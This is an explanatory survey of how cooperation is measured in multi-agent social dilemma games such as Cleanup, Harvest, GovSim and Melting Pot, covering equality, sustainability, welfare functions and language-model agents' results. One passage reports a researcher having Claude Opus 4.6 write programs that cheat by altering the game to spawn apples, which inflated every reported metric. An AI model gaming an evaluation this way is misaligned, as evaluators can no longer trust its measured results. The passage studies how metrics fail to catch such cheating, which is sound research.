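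Orchard lifetime has the same weakness as the number of apples left on the map. An orchard can last a long time just because the team harvests badly, without any restraint, and its lifetime doesn't show which agent held back. An abstention score for each agent would show this.

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams, in which one Claude Opus 5.5 agent played with one agent each from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. The results were very different in the two games.

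In the cleaning game, Claude's share of the cleaning grew from trial to trial, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent detected that one of the others never cleaned, but kept cleaning anyway. Its return was far below that of agents in an all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team ate more apples in total than any single-model team except Claude's.

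The record of cleared tiles shows that Claude gave up reward to do clearing that much of the others' success depended on. Without that record, a researcher would call the team successful based on its total reward, but might conclude from the individual returns alone that Claude played badly.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good, but this probably understates the other agents' contribution. In one game, Claude's own notes list three teammates who were lightening waste, one of whom also cleared some. Without their help, Claude would have had to do every stage itself.

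In the harvesting game, Claude lost its advantage and earned about as much as everyone else. The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as the other models' own teams did. Claude's agents soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and one noted, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." They still tried to pick each apple at its most valuable stage. In one game, the Claude agent used its beam on the worst offender once or twice, without stopping it.

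The rules of the two games explain much of this difference. Waste comes back slowly, so a tile that one agent clears benefits the whole team for a while, including the agent that cleared it, and one agent can do some of the others' cleaning for them. An apple that one agent leaves on the tree helps regrowth only until another agent eats it. Here four others were ready to, so one agent couldn't make up for their overharvesting by eating less itself.

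The harvesting result also shows why the record needs to cover the whole episode. A reader who saw only the last trial would think Claude's agent had defected from the start, but it stopped holding back only after others had taken what it saved.

### How much three seeds can show

Each seed in *OpenSocialJax* is one episode of five trials, and the agents keep their notes from one trial to the next. Each model therefore has three independent episodes per game, not fifteen. The mixed teams provide even less evidence about each model, because it has only one agent in each of three episodes.

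Three maps are too few for close comparisons, and they are a tiny sample of the tens of millions of possible rule sets. GLM-5.3-Flash is in a different row of the table from Claude because its returns fell, and one unusual map could account for that fall. The exhausted orchards are much better evidence, because they occurred in all 120 trials (eight models on three maps, with five trials each).

### Taking turns

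A team can also divide the work over time, so that every agent spends some of the episode at the river. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles et al., 2019) trained agents to imitate how much another agent contributed. In Cleanup, the agent they imitated periodically went to the river and several imitators followed. Contributions stayed fairly equal, unlike in the guilt-averse teams of 2018, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

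Hughes and colleagues measured turn-taking among people from the order in which players entered the river to clean. A group scores 0 if the same person takes every turn, and 1 if at least four other turns always pass before anyone goes again. Two players who alternate score about 0.25. Groups averaged 0.62 when players were identifiable and 0.58 when they were anonymous, and groups with higher scores tended to have higher collective returns.

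The researchers conclude that people solved the game by taking turns, but the scores only weakly support this. Five players who entered the river in a random order, with equal chances each time, would score about 0.59, and the identifiable groups scored barely above that. They may have rotated more than this comparison suggests, because a group in which some people go to the river more often than others would score below 0.59 by chance. The study's learning agents, which received a penalty for contributing less than the average, scored 0.75 when identifiable, which is better evidence of rotation.

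Roles can also rotate between episodes. Suppose two of five agents clean in each episode and clear 50 tiles each. Each cleaner eats 40 apples and each harvester eats 340, for a group total of 1,100. After five episodes, the group total is 5,500 whether the same two agents always clean or each agent cleans in two of the five episodes. Fixed roles leave each cleaner with 200 apples and each harvester with 1,700, while rotation leaves every agent with 1,100.

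The effective number of cleaners is 2 in each episode, whether roles rotate or stay fixed. To detect the rotation, a researcher has to add up each agent's cleared tiles over all five episodes before calculating the shares. The number is then 5 with rotation and still 2 with fixed roles. The per-trial figures for the language models can't rule out such rotation, although in several notes the agents planned to keep harvesting while the same teammates cleaned.

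### What would make specialisation fair?

One reasonable standard is that nobody should be worse off than if everyone had shared the cleaning equally. Suppose that equal sharing would give each of the five agents 180 apples per episode, because they would all waste time walking back and forth, and that specialising raises the total from 900 to 1,100. If the agents rotate roles, each averages 220 apples, so everyone gains. If roles are fixed, the two cleaners get only 40 each, which is 140 less than under equal sharing. The harvesters could give each cleaner 140 apples and still have about 247 each, but Cleanup has no action for giving apples away.

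Checking only whether the cleaners do better than they would with a dirty river is too lenient a test. If no one cleans, nobody eats anything, so a cleaner who gets even one apple would pass.

Rotation is also less attractive when some agents are better at the job. In *OpenSocialJax*, agents that knew two or three of the tool combinations treated about 15.6 tiles per 100 steps spent preparing tools or cleaning, while agents that knew only one treated 9.3. Replacing a skilled cleaner with a novice could therefore mean about 40 per cent fewer tiles treated in the same number of steps. But an agent in this game learns a combination only by firing the tool itself. Agents that leave the cleaning to others early on stay bad at it, which gives the team a good reason to keep the same agents at the river.

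## What does the total hide about who gets the reward and when?

The total doesn't show how evenly agents share reward or when they collect it, so Perolat and colleagues also report equality and sustainability. Each of these measures can mislead on its own.

### Equality among the five harvesters

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N\,U}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

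Here $U$ is the collective return, and the sum is over the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair once. Suppose four of the five harvesters restrain themselves and earn 16 apples each, while one strips the trees and earns 26. The four gaps of 10 add up to 40. The total is 90, so equality is 1 − 40/(5 × 90), or about 0.91.

| Agents that restrain | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
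| 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.00 |

Equality is 1 both when all five agents restrain themselves and when all five strip the resource, so it doesn't distinguish success from collapse. If the agents switch to stripping one after another, equality falls and then recovers, while the total falls throughout.

Equality also depends on the period over which returns are added. If two cleaners eat 40 apples each and three harvesters eat 340 each, equality for that episode is 0.67. If the five agents rotate these roles evenly over five episodes, equality is still 0.67 in each episode, but it is 1 when returns are added over all five.

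### The bottom of the scale

If all returns are zero or more, equality is at least $1/N$, its value when one agent takes everything. This is because the gap between two such returns is at most their sum, and each agent belongs to $N-1$ pairs, so the gaps add up to at most $N-1$ times the total. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for two agents, but for twelve agents it could mean that six of them share all the apples evenly.

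This lower limit disappears when fines or cleaning costs make some returns negative. Suppose two agents have returns of 10 and −8. The gap is 18, the total is 2, and equality is 1 − 18/(2 × 2) = −3.5. Adding 100 to each return leaves the gap unchanged but raises equality to 0.96. If the returns are 10 and −12, the total is −2 and the formula gives 6.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfect equality. If the total is zero, equality is undefined.

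In games with negative returns, a list of the individual returns is therefore more informative than the equality score.

### When the reward arrives

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect reward:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{t}_i$$

Here $\bar{t}_i$ is the average time step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest steadily throughout score about 500. Agents that harvest steadily but use up everything in the first 200 steps score about 100.

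The measure detects early exhaustion well. In the 2017 Harvest experiment, it was already falling while the total was still near its peak. In the Cleanup game of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, agents that followed a script of always walking to the nearest apple and never cleaning scored only 16, because they got nearly all their apples at the very start.

However, a late start also raises the score. Suppose one Cleanup team cleans its river by step 100 and then eats four apples per step until step 1,000. A second team takes until step 600 to clean its river and then eats at the same rate. The first team collects 3,600 apples and has a sustainability of about 550, while the second collects 1,600 and has a sustainability of about 800.

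Poor harvesting does not necessarily lower the sustainability score either. In the Gathering game of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a simple Q-learner scored 508 and the best group 503, although the best group collected six times as many apples. Apples in that game return on a timer, so both groups could keep harvesting until the end.

Sustainability also gives every agent equal weight, however little it collects. If one agent eats 100 apples at an average time of step 50 and another eats one apple at step 950, the score is 500. An agent that never eats has no average time, so researchers have to decide how to treat an agent that only cleans.

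### Does the stock survive?

Recording how long the stock lasts, as orchard lifetime does, detects exhaustion more directly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that reports several such measures. In its fishery, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. GovSim's pasture and polluted-river scenarios use the same mathematics.

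GovSim has these measures beside each agent's gain:

- survival time, the number of months the stock lasts, up to 12;
- survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months;
- efficiency, the group's catch as a share of 600 tons, with a maximum of 1;
- equality, calculated as above;
- over-usage, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level.

The figure of 600 comes from catching 50 tons from a full lake in each of 12 months, since the 50 tons left double back to 100. A group could catch 650 by emptying the lake in the last month, but its efficiency would still be 1. The published formula for over-usage compares one agent's catch with the sustainable catch for the whole group. If the code does the same, five agents could each take 20 tons and empty a full lake without any of them counting as an overuser.

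GPT-4o did best among the 2024 models. Its groups survived in 53.3 per cent of runs and lasted 9.3 months on average. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents never got past the first month, yet their equality was 0.91, close to GPT-4o's 0.94. Equality was more useful when Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents. Equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 to 35. The group was doing worse, and the drop in equality showed that the losses were uneven.

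Later studies show how much the set-up affects these results. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim on the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and did not let the agents communicate. With a basic reasoning prompt, groups lasted 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds on average and gained 155 units. With a prompt that asked each agent to work out a division of the resource, the same model lasted 85.2 per cent of the rounds and gained 400. (These gains are for the whole group, whereas the 2024 figures are per agent. A collapse in the first round is a gain of 100 in one paper and 20 in the other.)

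In the four-player game of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which resembles GovSim, language-model agents with equal power kept the pool near its capacity. Unequal power made the pool collapse earlier and more often.

Longer survival doesn't always mean more reward. In the pasture scenario of Yuan and colleagues, the division prompt gave 72.0 per cent survival and a gain of 254. A competing prompt gave 49.7 per cent survival and a gain of 257, a difference in gain that is within the margin of error. The longer-lasting groups gained roughly 29 units per round survived, compared with 43 for the others. They may have gained less per round because they kept a smaller stock alive. A pasture with 60 units left can supply 30 per round indefinitely, while a full one can supply 50.

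The fishery model in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) shows how large this loss can be. In the model, the same fishing effort catches less when the stock is smaller. A strategy counts as sustainable if the stock lasts for all 500 steps, and in a large enough fishery it lasts even if everyone fishes at full effort. Suppose the fishery is 5 per cent larger than the minimum size for this. By the model's equations, with the growth rate used in the experiments, fishing at full effort eventually yields about 12 per cent of the unfished stock per step. If everyone cuts their effort by 29 per cent, the yield rises to about 33 per cent. Both strategies count as sustainable, although the second catches nearly three times as much.

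Survival and equality can also rank groups differently. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a harder variant of GovSim. In one set of runs, groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents had the highest equality of eight models, 0.97, but lasted the fewest rounds, 2.8 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups lasted 10.8 rounds with an equality of 0.87. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports five of GovSim's six measures, leaving out efficiency, and combines results into one score that emphasises survival and low over-usage. A combined score makes comparison easier, but choosing its weights means choosing how much lost harvest an extra month of survival is worth.

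### Welfare functions that include distribution

Researchers can also replace the sum with a welfare function that depends on how the agents share the reward. The simplest is the minimum, the return of the worst-off agent. Another is the geometric mean, the $N$th root of all the returns multiplied together, which economists call Nash social welfare.

Alpha-fairness, which comes from research on sharing capacity in computer networks, covers a whole range of such functions:

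$$U_\alpha = \begin{cases} \sum_i \dfrac{R_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \neq 1 \\[2ex] \sum_i \log R_i & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

$\alpha$ sets how much extra weight goes to agents with low returns. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula is the ordinary sum. At $\alpha = 1$, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches ranking by the minimum return. One more apple for an agent with return $R_i$ adds about $R_i^{-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 1$ an apple for an agent with 40 counts 8.5 times as much as one for an agent with 340.

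In the earlier example, two cleaners get 40 apples each and three harvesters get 340 each. If they had shared the cleaning equally, each would have had 180.

| Measure | Fixed roles | Shared cleaning | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,100 | 900 | Fixed roles |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 135.9 | 134.2 | Fixed roles |
| Geometric mean | 144 | 180 | Shared cleaning |
| Minimum | 40 | 180 | Shared cleaning |

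The ranking changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.56. Choosing $\alpha$ is a judgement about how much total reward to give up for a fairer distribution, because nothing in the game determines whether $\alpha$ should be above or below that value.

The minimum and the geometric mean of the five harvesters' rewards distinguish restraint from collapse, which the equality score does not. Both are 20 when all five show restraint and 10 when all five strip the resource.

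These measures also have weaknesses. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent, so 41 apples for each of the five agents scores higher than the fixed roles, even though the total would drop from 1,100 to 205. The geometric mean is zero if any agent earns nothing, so a productive team whose full-time cleaner earns nothing scores the same as a team that never cleaned. The geometric mean, like alpha-fairness for most values of $\alpha$, doesn't work with negative returns, so neither can be used in many games with fines.

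### Fair cooperation by adjusting gradients

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) presents FCGrad, a method meant to make agents' returns more equal during training without losing the benefits of cooperation. Each agent calculates two gradients, one for its own expected return and one for the group's average return. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a policy increases some quantity fastest.

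If the two gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted average of them. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the agent gives priority to whichever return is currently lower:

$$g = g_{\text{low}} - \frac{g_{\text{low}} \cdot g_{\text{high}}}{\lVert g_{\text{high}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{high}}$$

The subtraction removes the part of the update that would reduce the higher of two returns, the agent's own and the group's average. If the step is small enough, a cleaner that earns less than the average therefore improves its own return and leaves the average nearly unchanged. An agent that earns more than the average instead improves the average and leaves its own return nearly unchanged.

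Kim and Sycara prove that the gap between an agent's own return and the group's average shrinks to zero under certain assumptions, including that conflicts keep recurring. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. The proof also covers changes to only one agent's policy, but the other agents change during training too.

They tested the method on groups of four in modified versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with four random seeds. In Cleanup, two agents started near the waste and two near the orchard. In Harvest, two started near the apples and two farther away. Converting the published Gini coefficients gives these equality scores:

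| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average return | 0.442 | 0.818 |
| Own return | 0.478 | 0.864 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.464 | 0.913 |
| Weighted average of gradients | 0.734 | 0.854 |
| FCGrad | 0.777 | 0.907 |

In Cleanup, agents trained on the group's average return cooperated, but one of them took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. FCGrad produced a similar average return and the highest geometric mean and minimum return. However, a simple weighted average of the two gradients, with no rule for conflicts, produced most of the same gain in equality.

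In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest average, geometric mean and minimum return. Inequity aversion had slightly higher equality, so it would look like the best method by that measure alone, but its returns were poor. FCGrad's advantage is more convincing because it appears in both the total and the return of the worst-off agent.

### Social measures as feedback

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego tested whether these measures can help a language model write better policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a Python program that chose an agent's actions in Gathering or Cleanup. Ten agents ran identical copies of the program, with access to the full game state. After each test, the model saw its program and the results and wrote a new version, three times in all.

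In one condition, the feedback contained only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also contained efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The instructions in both conditions were to maximise reward per agent. The table gives average efficiency, which here means collective return per step, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

| Game and model | Reward alone | With social measures |
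|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |

The additional feedback made little difference in Gathering. In Cleanup, it was associated with 20 per cent higher efficiency for Claude and 54 per cent for Gemini.

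Gallego attributes this to "feedback aliasing," in which different mistakes can produce the same average reward. A Cleanup group can earn too little because too few agents clean and the apples stop growing, or because too many clean and too few harvest. A model given only the reward cannot determine whether to add or remove cleaners.

Suppose two of the ten agents clean and lose 60 each, while the other eight earn 140 each. The total is 1,000. If seven agents clean and lose 60 each, while the other three earn about 473 each, the total is still 1,000. Equality is 0.68 with two cleaners and −0.12 with seven. Sustainability would probably be low with two cleaners, because the apples would run out early. The model can therefore use these measures to determine whether to increase or decrease the number of cleaners.

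The published example programs for Cleanup fit this explanation. The program written with feedback on social measures sent more agents to clean as waste increased, while the one written with feedback on reward alone let only four particular agents clean, each at a fixed level of waste. Gathering has no comparable choice between two opposite corrections, which may explain why the extra feedback made little difference there.

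However, the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Efficiency and average reward are the same total on different scales, so any new information had to come from the other three measures or from the definitions. The definitions describe sustainability as preserving resources and peace as avoiding attacks, which may have suggested better strategies regardless of the scores. A condition with the definitions but no scores would test this.

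Each condition also had only three independent runs, with each program played on five seeds. Testing the same program repeatedly shows how reliable it is, but not how often the model would write a good one. Even if all three runs with social measures had beaten all three without them, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. The ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap considerably.

Gemini's average equality in Cleanup rose from 0.13 to 0.54, but most of that increase may not reflect smaller gaps between agents. Equality also rises when the total grows and the gaps stay the same. A 54 per cent higher total with unchanged gaps would raise equality from 0.13 to about 0.43.

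Claude's first attempts at Cleanup had an average equality of −3.06, with values as low as −15.9. Values this extreme can occur when the total reward is near zero, and they can dominate an average. The Q-learner used for comparison had negative efficiency throughout its reported range. The published formula would then give an equality of at least 1, but the reported average was 0.20. Either the code handles negative totals differently from the formula, or the averages combine episodes with positive and negative totals.

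Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that cheated by altering the game. In Cleanup, a program that created new apples at every step raised efficiency to 5.99 and sustainability to 500.5, both higher than any legitimate program achieved. Reporting social measures alongside the total didn't expose the cheating, because the cheat improved them too.

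## Whose rewards should be added up when the agents differ?

The collective return counts every agent in the game equally. Equal weighting is harder to justify when researchers are testing only some of the agents, or when one agent earns three times as much per apple as another.

### Teams of copies

Many published totals come from agents that play only with others from their own training group. For the main PPO training curves in *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues gave all the agents one shared neural network. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses four games from Melting Pot but leaves out Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar partners, because it studies teamwork among agents that trained together.

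The total reward of such a team shows how well a policy does when every agent follows it. In the five-harvester example, a restrained policy earns 20 apples per agent when all five follow it. If the other four agents strip the trees, a restrained agent earns 4 apples, but it would earn 10 if it stripped them too.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained some agents on the group's average reward in a multiplayer Stag Hunt. Some of these agents scored about as well in training as self-interested ones, but their scores were closer to those of random play when they played with unfamiliar agents. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

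### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot tests how agents do with partners they have never met:

1. Researchers train a population of agents in a game by any method they like. These are the agents under test, which Melting Pot calls the focal population.
2. The designers separately train a background population and keep it out of the researchers' training. In Clean Up, for instance, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning.
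3. Each test scenario fills some places in the game with tested agents and the rest with background agents. The tested agents are in the majority in "resident" scenarios and in the minority in "visitor" scenarios.
4. The agents play without any further training, and the score is the average return of the $m$ tested agents alone:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested}} R_i$$

5. The designers rescale the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1.

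The worst agent is usually one that acts at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", trained on the test scenario to maximise its own reward. Exploiters did badly in some scenarios of Clean Up and Harvest, where selfish play destroys the supply of apples, so a score of 1 is not always close to the best possible result.

The protocol draws each tested agent independently, which penalises fixed roles. Suppose a team of five has learned to use two full-time cleaners and three full-time harvesters. Five independent draws from that population would produce exactly two cleaners only about 35 per cent of the time, and no cleaners 8 per cent of the time. Another test, universalization, fills every place with copies of one agent. This team would score zero on it, because the copies would either all clean or all harvest, and the team needs both to earn any reward.

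### An exploiter among cooperators

The five harvesters show how the score can reward exploitation. Suppose the background agents always restrain their harvest. If the tested agents do too, everyone earns 20 and the total is 100. If the tested agents all strip the trees, the results depend on how many of them there are:

| Tested agents | Their score | Each background agent earns | Collective return |
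|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 16 | 90 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 80 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 70 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 60 |

Stripping always lowers the total, but one or two tested agents score more than 20 by doing it. Each tested agent that strips gains 10 apples but lowers every agent's return by 4, including its own, so it changes the combined return of the $m$ tested agents by $10 - 4m$. This is positive for one or two tested agents and negative for three or four. With these payoffs, the score rewards exploitation in visitor scenarios and restraint in resident ones.

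Using both kinds of scenario helps, but only against policies that always behave the same way. Averaged over one scenario with a single tested agent and one with four, constant restraint and constant stripping both score 20. An agent that can tell the scenarios apart scores 23 by stripping when it is the only tested agent and holding back when there are four. Ranking by total reward would put constant restraint first with an average of 100, followed by the agent that switches with 95 and constant stripping with 75.

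### The case for each score

The total has a weakness too, because it gives agents credit for letting others exploit them. A lone tested agent scores higher on it by holding back while four background agents strip the trees, even though that agent would earn more by joining in. The Claude agent that kept cleaning for four other models in *OpenSocialJax* was in a similar position, earning a low return in a productive team. A company choosing an agent to act on its behalf would want to know about that low return.

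*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives a more practical reason for scoring only the tested agents. Melting Pot includes zero-sum games, where the total reward never changes, and the designers wanted one clear measure for the whole suite. They recommend reporting the average and inequality of the background agents' returns as secondary measures, partly because harm to background agents may indicate how the tested agents would affect people.

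With $m$ tested agents and $n$ background agents, the total reward is $m$ times the tested agents' average plus $n$ times the background agents' average. If exploitation raises the tested agents' average by $x$ and lowers the background average by $y$, the total falls when $ny > mx$.

In the 2021 experiments, agents trained on the group's average reward generally scored lower on average than self-interested agents. But background agents earned more on average when they played with the agents trained on group reward than when they played with the self-interested ones.

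### What the contest winners did

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 public contest in which teams competed for the best Melting Pot score. The final round tested entries from 23 teams in 51 hidden scenarios across four games, including Clean Up. Eight teams beat the best published baseline.

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they defined as the sum of all players' returns. But they ranked teams by the tested agents' return alone. To connect this ranking to social welfare, they used only scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. Agents may still have an incentive to exploit others in these scenarios, because exploitation can earn them more than cooperation, as it does for the lone harvester.

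High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low returns. The problem was worst in entries with hand-written rules, including the winner's. In the game Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls for reward, the winning agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as a background agent, and later hunted those they could reach. The organisers also show two tested agents eliminating the only background agent in view and then dividing the territory between themselves.

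The winner's behaviour in Clean Up was less one-sided. Its agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to harvest. A cleaner could leave after seeing two or three other players in the water. In one scenario, background agents clean once somebody else starts. Tested agents used this kind of coordination to get them cleaning, then ate apples themselves. Trivedi and colleagues say this isn't necessarily antisocial, which is reasonable, because an extra cleaner might have added little.

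The contest gives good evidence that an agent can score highly by exploiting strangers, but weaker evidence about how much the groups lost overall, because a lower background return doesn't always mean a lower total. The organisers concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial strategies.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities the high-scoring entries had. Each scenario was labelled with its social demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and a statistical model estimated how well each entry did with and without each demand. High-scoring entries did especially well when the demands were absent, while some lower-scoring ones had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following.

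These estimates don't directly measure cooperation. The model infers an entry's reciprocity from its own score in scenarios labelled as requiring reciprocity, so an entry that scored well by exploiting reciprocating agents would also appear able to reciprocate. The study shows more about which scenarios the winners scored well in than about how they treated other agents.

The next contest, held in 2024 with language-model agents, kept the resident and visitor scenarios but based the score on the proportion of agents that play jointly cooperative strategies (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The organisers chose this measure partly to avoid comparing different agents' welfare. In the five-harvester example, it ranks outcomes exactly as the total does, so it too favours a lone cooperator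 among defectors. Like a Schelling diagram, it also depends on which strategies the designers label as cooperative.

### Apples worth 0.5 and 1.5

Even when every agent's reward should be counted, the rewards may not be on the same scale. In Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share a field of berries in three colours. A player earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more of the field has the same colour, so the group benefits from agreeing on one. By default, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green. If everyone eats the same number of berries, an all-red field and an all-green field give the same total, so the total doesn't show which group got its preferred colour.

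A different kind of inequality can make the total misleading about the harvest itself. *Fairness over Equality* introduces a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5. Here are three invented outcomes under those rules:

| Each low-reward agent eats | Each high-reward agent eats | Apples eaten | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
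| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 140 | 700 | 1,050 | 0.50 |

When all agents eat the same amount, the high-reward agents contribute three quarters of the total reward. Giving every apple to them raises the total by half. In the last row, the group eats 30 per cent fewer apples and half its members get nothing, but the total is higher than under equal harvesting. The equality measure is also hard to interpret, because it is only 0.75 when all ten agents eat the same number of apples.

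### Fairness methods that misfire

*Fairness over Equality* tests whether methods that reward equal returns still work when agents are unequal. It uses the version of Harvest with unequal rewards and another in which five of the ten agents have a wider time-out beam. It also uses Coins, a two-player game in which a player gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In one unequal version of Coins, one player gets 0.5 per coin and the other gets 1.5, with different penalties. In another, when one particular player takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

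The researchers trained ordinary self-interested agents, inequity-averse agents, and agents with a social value orientation, which is a target for how reward is split, as in the work of McKee and colleagues. They ran ten trials per method and measured returns separately for each type of agent. In Harvest they also recorded sustainability, peace and the number of agents each type hit. In Coins they also recorded the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's own colour.

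Inequity aversion failed in Harvest with unequal rewards. The low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The researchers attribute this to the large penalty for earning less than others. If every agent ate 0.3 apples per step, then with the study's settings, a low-reward agent's penalty would settle at about 4.6 per step, while its apples would earn it only 0.15. Eating would still reduce the penalty, since every apple narrows the gap. But most of the penalty depends on what others eat, which may have made the benefit of the agent's own actions hard to learn.

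Agents with a social value orientation had higher returns, but the low-reward agents attacked the high-reward ones. Both types hit others about equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time out of play, so the low-reward agents must have been targeting them. These hits helped close the gap in rewards. A Peace score for the whole group would have measured how much time was lost without identifying which agents lost it.

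Unequal abilities had less predictable effects. In Coins, the player that could make coins of its own colour appear earned less than its opponent when both were self-interested, because the opponent took most of those coins. In Harvest, inequity aversion raised returns and peace compared with self-interested training, but widened the gap between agents with ordinary and wide beams.

### What rescaling assumes

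The study's main remedy is to compare each agent with its own past results. The new method converts the fading running total that inequity aversion uses, $e_{i,t}$, to a position between the lowest and highest values that agent $i$ has reached so far:

$$\tilde e_{i,t} = \frac{e_{i,t} - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

If one agent's running total has ranged from 0 to 2 and another's from 0 to 6, values of 1 and 3 both become 0.5, so neither agent appears to be ahead. The method uses these rescaled values only for the fairness penalties, and the reported returns stay on their original scales.

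The researchers made two further changes. They gave agents with more influence a stronger social incentive, and they let agents estimate others' positions from the agents in view instead of giving them everyone's rewards. With all three changes, both types cooperated in Harvest with unequal rewards, and the difference in their peace scores disappeared. Gaps between agents with different beams also narrowed or disappeared. The experiments don't separate the effects of the three changes, and the researchers set the strength of the social incentive by hand for each type of agent.

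Rescaling can also hide real disadvantages. In one of the study's examples, two prisoners face the same dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to each of that prisoner's possible sentences. Rescaling gives both prisoners identical payoffs, which makes it easier to see who cooperated. But it also removes the five extra years, which matter a great deal to how well off the prisoners are. Adding rescaled returns assumes that moving from the bottom to the top of an agent's range is worth the same for every agent. Welfare theory has to justify this kind of equal weighting separately.

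When an apple is worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to another, the right way to add up their rewards depends on what the numbers represent. If the agents benefit equally from an apple and only the units differ, counting apples or rescaling the rewards corrects the distortion caused by the units. If an apple really does three times as much good for one agent, the original total should favour that agent, and rescaling would remove a real difference in benefit.

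The result also depends on how researchers set the minimum and maximum of each range. An agent that others have kept away from the trees all episode has a low personal maximum, so it can look as well off as one in a rich patch. Melting Pot's scores had a related problem in Coins. Random play earned a large negative return there, so every trained population looked good after rescaling, even though Agapiou and colleagues saw from the agents' behaviour that none had learned to cooperate.

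## What happens when agents are trained on the total instead of their own reward?

In most of the experiments described so far, each agent learned from its own reward and researchers added up the returns afterwards. Researchers can also use the total as the reward that agents learn from. In common-reward training, every agent receives the same reward at each step, whoever ate the apples:

$$r^{\text{common}}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{N} r_{j,t}$$

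Some researchers train agents on the average reward per agent instead of the total. The rules of the game don't change, so researchers can still count what each agent ate. These individual returns can be very unequal.

Common-reward training removes the conflict of interest between agents. But they may still fail to coordinate, or to learn which of their actions helped.

### The five harvesters with a common reward

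The total includes the externality, which an agent's own reward leaves out. If one of the five harvesters strips the trees, its own reward rises by 6 but the total falls by 10, so it is penalized for stripping them only if it is trained on the total.

| Other agents that restrain | Own reward: restrain / strip | Total: restrain / strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 10 | 60 / 50 |
| 2 | 12 / 18 | 80 / 70 |
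| 4 | 20 / 26 | 100 / 90 |

Restraint is dominant with the common reward, although discounting can still favour stripping. The game has become fully cooperative.

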